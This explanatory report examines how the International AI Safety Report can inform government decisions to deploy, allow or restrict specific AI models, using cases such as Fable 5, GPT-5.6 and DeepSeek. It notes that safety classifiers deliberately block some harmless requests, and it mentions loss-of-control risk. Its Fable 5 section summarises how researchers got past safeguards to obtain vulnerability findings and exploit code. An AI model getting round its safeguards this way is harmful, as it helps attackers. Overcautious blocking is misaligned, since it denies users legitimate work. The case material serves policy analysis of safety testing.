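# The International AI Safety Report as evidence for national decisions to deploy an AI model

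## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is it for?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on advanced artificial intelligence. It covers what the technology can do, what risks it brings and how developers and governments can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. About 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy) nominate people to comment on the drafts. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026.

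Bengio and his co-authors wrote the International AI Safety Report for policymakers, who sometimes face a decision about a single model rather than a whole technology. A health ministry may have to decide whether to accept a supplier's offer of a particular model, or a regulator whether to allow one on sale. The Report contains no verdict on any single model, and how it can inform such decisions depends on how it is produced.

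Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, define general-purpose AI as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas older software usually had one function. Their examples include language systems such as GPT-5, image and video generators, AI agents (systems that act with limited human oversight) and programs that predict the structure of many classes of biological molecule. A model is the trained core of such a product. It is a neural network, made up of very many simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. A system is the product people use, which combines the model with an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps access to the web or to a department's files. Many systems can share one model and still behave quite differently.

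A system card is a developer's report on its own safety tests of a model. An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their public release. The UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had begun testing systems before their release by the time of its *Third progress report*. Such institutes also cooperate through an international network, which had ten initial members according to NIST, the US standards agency.

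### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI through an independent international report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page of the first edition. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver the report. In February 2024 the UK government announced an advisory panel and a set of guiding principles. The government was inspired partly by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science.

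An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The full 2025 Report followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the next summit in Paris. Bengio's team also publishes Key Updates, which are short, focused reports, between full editions. The first, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, as the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) records. In an accompanying article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". Another Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. The 2026 Report came out on 3 February 2026, with a summit in India due later that month.

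As of early December 2026, there is no sign in news coverage or on government websites of a later Key Update, or of a date for a third edition. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a page that officials revised in June 2026, still describes the November text as the second of two. Every full edition has come out just before a summit, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives 21 and 22 June 2027 as the dates of the next one. A third edition in the first half of 2027 would fit the pattern, but that is a guess.

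It is also unclear who would run it. In January 2025 the UK government committed to providing the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and it confirmed Bengio as chair only for that year. Both arrangements carried over into the 2026 edition. The UN has since set up its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations, the panel has 40 members and is charged with producing annual reports. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio and colleagues had already narrowed the scope of the 2026 Report, partly to complement the UN's work.

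### Who writes it and who comments

Just over 30 people write the Report. The lead writers of the 2026 Report, working under Bengio, were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computing research institute. Most of the other writers work at universities, think tanks and research organisations. The figure of 100 experts in nearly every announcement also includes advisers and the governments' nominees.

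Outside specialists first review early drafts on their own subjects. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel (the nominees of the countries and international organisations), senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The senior advisers, who hold quite different views, include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of inflated claims about AI. Bengio and the writers consider all the comments and adopt those they find appropriate.

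The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures, gives the chair, Bengio, final authority over each report's scope, choice of writers and content, including its wording. The panel must meet at least twice for each report, and Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring its members to a consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

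The UK government drew up these procedures for the first report and its interim version, and intended to review them before any later one. Its notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described the panel's work in the same terms after an update in July 2025, when the second edition was already in preparation. A ministry that wants to know whether its own nominee objected to a finding should therefore look in the footnotes. However, a lack of objections is weak evidence that a government agrees, because the panel gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 Report and a nominee who does not object to a sentence has not committed a government to it.

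The nominees come from government, industry and academia. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, updated on 4 July 2025, lists an adviser from the AI Office for the EU, the chief technology officer of the Sony Group for Japan, and academics for Brazil and Chile. The UK government expects panel members to share and promote the findings in their own countries. The easiest person for an official to ask about a confusing passage is probably their own country's nominee.

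The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute and, for the 2026 Report, also at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute with which Bengio has long worked. Its staff recruit the writers on the chair's behalf, collect the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise on making the text suitable for policy readers. These tasks are administrative, though the last comes close to shaping the Report's content.

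Companies and governments can argue for changes to the Report, but the writers decide whether to make them. The UK government wrote that industry and governments had no influence over the content of the 2025 Report. That is true only in this narrow sense, since the same page welcomes the "valuable input" of industry leaders. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products a ministry may well be considering. The 2026 edition names the organisations that took part, so readers can at least see which ones had the chance to argue for changes.

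#### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States backed the first edition. In January 2025, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* listed it, with France and China, among the countries that had mandated the work. The country also had a nominee while the second edition was in preparation. The July 2025 list names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. In November, Bengio (2025), in *Second Key Update*, still put the panel at 30 countries, which matches the July list counting the United States.

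*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries, and the United States is the only one missing from the earlier 30. When the report was published, Bengio confirmed to the press that the United States had declined to back it. He said US officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Department of Commerce gave reporters no explanation, so it remains unknown whether the United States objected to the content or to international undertakings of this sort in general.

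The United States, home to several of the leading developers, no longer backs the Report. This has little effect on the findings, because the panel never had a vote on them. It matters more for the Report's use as common ground between governments, since a ministry that cites it in talks with American officials cannot assume that they accept it as a starting point.

### What kind of document it is

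Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 Report in its disclaimer as a synthesis of existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. They add that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, the governments that supported it, or the chair, although the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The writers did not test the models they discuss. The 2026 edition also includes new forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, but these are about AI development up to 2030 rather than particular products.

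The Report also makes no policy recommendations. The 2024 principles required neutrality on policy, and both full editions have kept to this, at least formally. The heading "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management" in the 2026 executive summary is a finding about what tends to work, though an official could easily take it for advice. The Report does not address whether a given government should require several layers of safeguards, or who should pay for them.

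The 30 or so countries behind the Report agreed at Bletchley that somebody independent should write it. That agreement did not cover its conclusions, though announcements of the Report often mention the countries and can give the impression that it did. A minister who cites the Report to defend a decision has the support of a broad group of researchers, but should not present the Report as the position of 29 governments.

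### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the Report's main purpose is to help policymakers with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. If it waits for conclusive data, it may leave people exposed to serious damage.

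In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Nobody had shown that they would, and it is still hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds novices back. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. If the worry was mistaken, they wasted effort and presumably blocked some legitimate questions from biologists. But if they had waited for proof, it might have come in the form of an attack.

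The Report eases the dilemma mainly by distinguishing between kinds of evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, for instance, now have robust empirical support. For risks that may arise from future capabilities, researchers still rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. An official who knows what kind of evidence supports a claim can better judge whether waiting another year is likely to bring stronger evidence. How much evidence is enough remains a political judgement that depends on the consequences of a mistake in either direction.

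The UN panel has since described much the same problem. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that clear evidence may arrive only after it is too late to act. That version mentions only the risk of delay. Bengio and colleagues also include the risk of acting too soon, so their formulation is more useful to a ministry, which has to answer for both kinds of error.

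### Three kinds of deployment decision

A deployment decision is a government's choice to use a particular model itself, to allow it on its market, or to restrict it. The government acts in a different capacity in each case, though officials sometimes discuss all three as a question of whether the model is safe.

A ministry that uses a model is a customer. For example, a tax office might adopt an assistant that drafts replies to taxpayers. The ministry chooses the system and version, decides which staff may use it and for what, and is directly responsible for wrong replies. It can also stop using the system, subject to its contract.

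When a government allows a model on its market, it accepts that companies and private citizens will use the model for purposes no official has chosen. Bengio and colleagues found that managing AI risks was still largely voluntary at the start of 2026, with only a few jurisdictions turning some practices into legal requirements. So in much of the world, a government allows a model simply by not intervening.

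A restriction can be anything from a ban to a delay or a limit on who may have access, and it can allow time to assess a model before its public release. In 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time for the model's capabilities to be assessed. The public launch followed on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities.

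The evidence dilemma affects each choice differently, largely because some are easier to undo. A ministry that regrets adopting a model for its own staff can withdraw it. A government that has kept a useful model out can let it in later, though hospitals, schools and firms will have gone without it in the meantime. Allowing a model can also be reversible if the developer runs it on its own servers and can cut off access. Open-weight models are different because anyone can download their trained parameters. Developers cannot recall them after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily, so a government that waits for better evidence before objecting to one may be too late to restrict it.

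## What does a ministry need to know before it deploys a particular model?

A ministry that wants to use, allow or restrict a model has to decide about one product in one setting, and most of its questions are practical. In an invented example, a health ministry in a country with no AI safety institute runs public clinics that receive more messages from patients than their nurses can answer. A supplier offers an AI agent built on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The agent would read each message, look up the patient's record, write a reply and send it. It could also book appointments. The ministry must decide whether the agent may answer patients without a nurse checking every reply.

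### The questions a decision turns on

The ministry first has to find out which model and version it would be getting, because one brand name can cover several models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in capability and price (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Test results for Sol, the strongest, may be a poor guide to Luna, the cheapest. The contract also needs to cover changes of version. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some business software adopts a developer's latest model automatically. The ministry could then test one model and end up using another.

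Safeguards and tools can change a product as much as the model does. An agent that only writes text can give bad advice, while one that manages bookings can also cancel a patient's operation. Safeguards can block legitimate use. Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers, small automated systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block some harmless requests too. When the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The safeguards also cover other subjects, so the health ministry would need to know whether any ordinary medical question triggers them, and which model would then reply.

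The ministry largely decides what the agent is used for and who uses it. Some patients want to know when the clinic opens, and others describe chest pain. Some are children, or are writing on behalf of an elderly parent. The ministry could let the agent handle appointments and send anything about symptoms to a nurse, which would probably reduce the risk more than choosing a better model.

Officials then have to consider what can go wrong, how often and how badly. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose the clinics receive 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them urgent, and the agent treats two of the urgent ones as routine. If it handles every other message perfectly, it is right 99.98% of the time but still wrongly reassures two seriously ill patients a day. The ministry also needs to know whether anyone would notice these mistakes, and whether a stranger could trick the agent into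 revealing somebody else's record.

Results from elsewhere may not hold for the local language and setting. Bengio and colleagues found that current systems perform worse in languages less common in their training data. They also caution that risks may take different forms across countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ. The agent would have to recognise local names for medicines, understand how people in the country describe pain and know which hospital accepts emergencies at night. A developer abroad is unlikely to have tested any of these abilities.

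Patients' messages are sensitive data, so the ministry must ask where they go, who can read them, how long the company keeps them and whether it trains on them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the country's law forbids foreign companies to store health records, the ministry cannot use the product on those terms, however good its medical answers are.

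Finally, the ministry needs to know whether it can reverse the decision and what the alternatives are. Switching off the agent is easy while the nurses are still there, and much harder a year after the clinics have cut those posts. Patients may now wait days for a reply, and some come to harm while waiting. Refusing the agent therefore carries risks too, which is the evidence dilemma on a small scale. The ministry could compare the agent with a simple booking form, or with a version that drafts replies for nurses to approve.

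The law will rarely require the developer to help answer these questions. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier model developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. The invented ministry would therefore have to get most of the information it needs through the contract, before signing it.

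### How much of this the Report covers

The table compares these needs with the 2026 Report.

| What the ministry needs to know | What the 2026 Report offers | What the ministry still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Names of leading models, as examples | How the version on offer performs, and when it may change |
| Safeguards and tools | General findings on how well safeguards work and on the added risks of agents | What this product blocks, and what this agent can do to records and bookings |
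| Use and users | A brief mention of useful applications in healthcare | Which messages patients send, and which ones a nurse should answer |
| What can go wrong, and how badly | The main kinds of failure, such as invented facts and misleading advice | How often this agent fails on urgent messages |
| Local language and setting | A general finding of weaker performance in less common languages | Results in the country's own language and clinics |
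| Data | Privacy is outside its scope | Where the messages go, and who keeps them |
| Reversibility | A warning that developers cannot recall open-weight models | Exit terms, and a fallback that works |
| Alternative | A focus on risks, with a short note on benefits | Whether nurses, or a simpler tool, would do better |

The Report is strongest on general risks. The right-hand column contains mostly facts about one product or one country, which no international review could be expected to collect. Privacy is an exception, because Bengio and colleagues chose to leave it out.

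The 2026 Report concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 Report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, according to a footnote on scope. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope because the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, and they preferred to work on those subjects and leave the wider social effects to others.

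Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects that many public-sector decisions depend on. This makes sense for a scientific review with limited space, but it makes the Report less useful to a ministry buying a product. The health ministry must know whether the agent gives worse answers to women or to members of a minority, and whether it may lawfully send messages abroad. If it also wants the agent to write health leaflets, it must consider copyright. A government with climate targets may ask how much electricity the service uses. Officials can go back to the 2025 Report for an overview of all four subjects, although that edition is nearly two years old.

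Governments have restricted several named products since early 2025, and the published accounts give some idea of the evidence they used.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

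The department gave little public explanation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay in the Harvard Law Review, reports that the department relied partly on an export rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China. The letter did not explain which of those uses the models made possible, and the essay expresses doubt that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Fortune (2026) reported that the underlying worry was that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic had the same understanding, but complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

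That evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the administration said that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

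Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

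Neither Anthropic's two statements nor the press accounts of the decision mention the Report. But the Report had stated in February that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. An official who knew this would have expected someone to get past Fable 5's safeguards eventually. The harder question was whether this particular technique gave attackers more than they could already get from other models, and answering it required testing Fable 5 alongside its competitors.

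The case also matters to governments that had no part in it. If the invented health ministry had built its agent on Fable 5, the agent would have been without its model from 12 June until July because of a dispute about hacking. Switching to another model would have taken time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their data restrictions, validation procedures and sector rules before switching, and a health service would have at least as much to check. It would need a second model already tested with its own patients' questions, or enough nurses to take over.

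### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The stated reason was security, and a source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

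OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Before the public launch on 9 July, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Accounts differ on whether the government made any decision. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted", although a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. An executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory federal licensing of models. OpenAI still waited for about two weeks, although it said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

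Axios named CAISI as the tester but reported none of its results, so outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own figures. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, OpenAI found that Sol could identify bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. On that basis, OpenAI placed Sol below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as "High", one level below "Critical", in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, for automated attempts to break the safeguards.

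None of these tests was about patients, and OpenAI concedes that no evaluation can represent every product configuration or real workflow. Neither its preview announcement nor the Axios reports mention the Report. The Report covers the government's concern, the use of AI in cyberattacks, but GPT-5.6 came out months after the 2026 edition, and officials could examine the model directly. A general review could add little for a government with its own testers and access to the developer's staff. The health ministry has neither, and it could not have learned from the American decision whether GPT-5.6 gives sound advice about a child's fever.

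### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Unlike in the American cases, most of the restrictions that followed concerned the company's handling of data and its exposure to the Chinese state.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force a year later. The Garante called the company's reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in its notice, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025). Its evidence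 was essentially that reply and the fact that the website still worked in Italy. The 2025 Report had come out the day before the order and addressed privacy, but the notice does not refer to it.

South Korea had much the same concern but resolved it sooner. In mid-February its data protection authority announced the suspension of new downloads, after DeepSeek admitted neglecting some of the country's privacy rules. The app became available again at the end of April, according to Claims Journal's *Government Regulators Increase Scrutiny of DeepSeek for Security and Privacy* (2025). Christakis and Raj attribute the faster resolution partly to the Korean authority's record of tough enforcement, which gave the company a reason to cooperate.

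The Australian government restricted only its own use of DeepSeek. On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, directed government bodies to remove the company's products from their systems and devices. She cited an "unacceptable level of security risk", the company's extensive data collection and the danger that a foreign government could demand access to the data. The evidence was a "threat and risks analysis" and advice from intelligence agencies, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The public notice, the Australian Government's *PSPF Direction Update* (2025), gives no further detail and does not mention the Report.

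The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, gave much fuller reasons in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*, published on 9 July 2025. The warning covers Chinese laws that require companies to help the intelligence services, a cyberattack on the Czech foreign ministry that the agency attributes to a Chinese state group, and technical faults in the mobile apps, such as outdated encryption and data sent unencrypted. Days after R1's launch, security analysts had found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. NÚKIB rated the threat "High", which on its scale means likely to very likely. Also on 9 July, the Czech government approved a resolution with instructions to ministries. The eight-page warning does not mention the Report.

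NÚKIB considered DeepSeek's app a threat, but it exempted the same trained models, which are open source, if an organisation runs them locally and they cannot contact the company's servers. If the health ministry ran an open model on its own servers, it would remove much of the worry about data, but it would have to maintain the safeguards itself and would still not know how well the model answers patients. NÚKIB also described censored and slanted answers about Chinese politics, but treated these as additional to its justification for the warning. A locally run copy may well retain some of that slant.

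Governments also took one another's decisions as evidence. NÚKIB listed ten countries and territories that had already acted, and argued that agreement among such a varied group pointed to an objective risk. On 11 September 2025 Belgium's minister for government modernisation banned DeepSeek from federal services as a preventive measure. The ban followed similar restrictions elsewhere and a review of the AI tools that federal services were using, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system*. Some governments on such a list may have been following the others, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. It is still a reasonable ground for caution in a country without its own testers, particularly when the measure only affects officials' phones.

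Copying another country's decision works less well for the health ministry. Banning an insecure app makes sense in almost any country, but whether to let an agent answer patients depends on the language, the clinics and the nurses available. The closest of these cases to that problem was a separate Italian investigation. According to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), the competition authority examined whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its answers could be false, and closed the case after the company accepted binding commitments. A health ministry would also have to know how often the answers are wrong.

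## What should a ministry make of the Report's hedges?

The Report gives test scores for some named models, such as GPT-5's result of about 25% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but not the rate at which a product would fail in a ministry's own setting. Most of its findings are general, and many come with a hedge (wording that marks a finding as uncertain, disputed or conditional). The 2026 Report hedges for several reasons, and a ministry can do more about some of them than others, though a busy official may take every hedge to mean that nobody knows.

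### What the hedges mean

Some hedges reflect missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI to produce fake intimate images and material for scams and blackmail. They call these harms well documented, but add that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited".

An official who reads that there is no sign of a harm should check whether anyone has looked for it. Bengio and colleagues found "no clear evidence" that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, but noted in the same sentence that systematic studies are lacking. A health minister who quoted only the first half would be presenting a shortage of research as evidence of safety. On jobs, by contrast, two national studies, in Denmark and the United States, looked for a link between AI and overall employment and found none, which is early evidence against one.

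In other cases researchers have looked and their results conflict, which the Report usually calls "mixed" evidence. Some studies of AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner) link heavy use to greater loneliness, others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. Bengio and colleagues think the effect depends on the user, the design of the chatbot and the pattern of use. If so, an average over all the studies would be of little use to a ministry, which would do better to look for the studies that most resemble its own plans.

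Results can also conflict because some are older than others. Early experiments on whether AI helps novices with steps towards a biological weapon found little or no effect. A more recent experiment, using models without the relevant safeguards, found substantial help. The early experiments had few participants, who may not have been typical, and the models have improved since. A reader who took "mixed" to mean "somewhere in the middle" would probably underestimate the newer models.

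Some hedges reflect a disagreement among experts that new test results are unlikely to settle soon. The clearest example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Economists also disagree about AI's effect on jobs, partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

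A ministry can ask whether its decision depends on the disputed assumption. Whether AI might escape human control in the 2030s matters little when deploying an agent that books appointments, but it matters more if a government wants agents to run part of the electricity grid. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect this risk: how critical the surrounding system is, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A ministry that buys a system can largely set all three without knowing which experts are right.

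### Forecasts and scenarios

Findings about the future almost inevitably carry a hedge. The forecasts and the four OECD scenarios in the 2026 edition make this uncertainty more concrete. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%, or 18% if they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

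The numbers let a ministry see how large the disagreement is and which assumption it depends on. Without numbers, "experts disagree" could mean a split between 8% and 20% or one between 1% and 90%. But none of these figures concerns a particular product, so a ministry cannot use them as the chance that its own system will fail.

In early 2026 the OECD considered four scenarios for AI development by 2030 plausible, but gave no probabilities for them. Progress could stall, leaving systems quick but unreliable and dependent on people's help. It could slow, so that systems become useful assistants, or continue, so that they can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. It could also accelerate until they match or surpass people at cognitive work.

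Scenarios like these are useful for testing a plan. Suppose the health ministry in the invented example signs a contract for its agent until 2030 and cuts nursing posts because it expects the agent to improve. If progress slows, nurses may still have to check the agent's replies, and the ministry would not make the savings it planned. If progress accelerates, the ministry could be paying for a product far worse than its rivals. A shorter contract with a right to change models would suit either case.

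### When a danger "could not be excluded"

The Report's hedge about biological weapons comes closest to a verdict on a named product. It states that in 2025 developers "could not exclude the possibility" that several new models might help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues name some of these models. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for danger, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, but activated safeguards for both as a precaution. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's safety framework.

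This wording gives no probability. Its meaning depends on how hard the developer looked and on what result would have been enough to exclude the danger. Researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because laws and treaties restrict experiments on weapons and published results could help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues also point out that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts a tester chooses, so it is hard to prove that a model cannot do something. With such methods, a developer might be unable to exclude the danger whether the true chance was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

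An official should read "could not exclude" as a statement about the burden of proof. The companies decided that doubt justified stronger safeguards but not withholding the models, and a government may decide differently.

### Why "likely" has no fixed meaning

Many readers will know the word "likely" from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where it is one of seven defined expressions of likelihood. Another, "as likely as not", means a chance of 33% to 66%, as Harris (2014) explains in *Evaluating the use of verbal probability expressions to communicate likelihood information*. The IPCC also rates confidence on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". Under guidelines from 2010, IPCC authors set the level by the quality and quantity of the evidence and by how far experts agree. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025),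 which uses IPCC statements to test language models, describes this scale.

Likelihood and confidence are separate. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and got heads about half the time can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone with a bent coin that nobody has tossed might also say 50%, but with very low confidence. After a run of five heads, the first person should barely change their estimate, while the second should raise theirs considerably.

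The 2026 Report adopts no such scale. Its introduction and its account of scope and method, where a reader would expect a table of terms, contain none. The Report uses "likely" much as people do in ordinary prose. In a table of cyber threats, for instance, AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to the trend in influence operations. For phishing, the Report explains that the work is clearly within AI's abilities and that several sources report attackers using it. For influence operations, it mentions only the reports of use. An official can see why one judgement is firmer, but not whether "likely" means 60% or 85%.

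There is a case for leaving the numbers out. If the evidence consists of a few incident reports, a percentage would suggest too much precision. A fixed scale also wouldn't guarantee that readers understood the terms. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on the probability terms. The participants' answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions.

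Budescu (2016) describes a much larger test, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, with a lower and an upper limit. In every sample, people placed the terms much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

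One group in that experiment saw the sentences with the IPCC's table of definitions, as in the published reports, and the other always saw a numerical range beside the words. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, report that the researchers urged the IPCC to put the ranges beside the words. The participants were members of the public, and officials used to statistics may do better. Still, a minister who reads that a failure is "very unlikely" could easily take that to mean a 15% chance when the adviser meant 2%.

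Other experiments suggest which words to treat with particular care. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the 2009 data and found that negative terms such as "unlikely" made people's judgements worse. People also interpret the same words differently depending on the subject. They take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, according to research reviewed in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*. Giving a number does not entirely remove the effect. In one experiment, people told that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria chose more certain words to describe it if the destination was Calcutta than if it was Honolulu. An official may similarly read "likely" as a higher chance when the subject is invented facts, a familiar failing of chatbots, than when it is a less familiar risk.

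A ministry can avoid some of this confusion by asking its advisers to give a range of probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance of inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, instead of claiming to know it is 40%. The ministry should not attribute the range to the Report, because it is the adviser's own judgement.

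### A worked example

Suppose the health ministry expects its agent to bring benefits worth 10 million in the first year, in whatever currency it uses. A serious failure, perhaps a series of missed emergencies followed by compensation claims and the hurried rehiring of nurses, would cost 200 million. If the chance of that failure is p, the average result of deployment, in millions, is:

10 − 200 × p

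This is positive only if p is below 5%. That threshold depends only on the benefits and the losses from failure, not on anything about the model.

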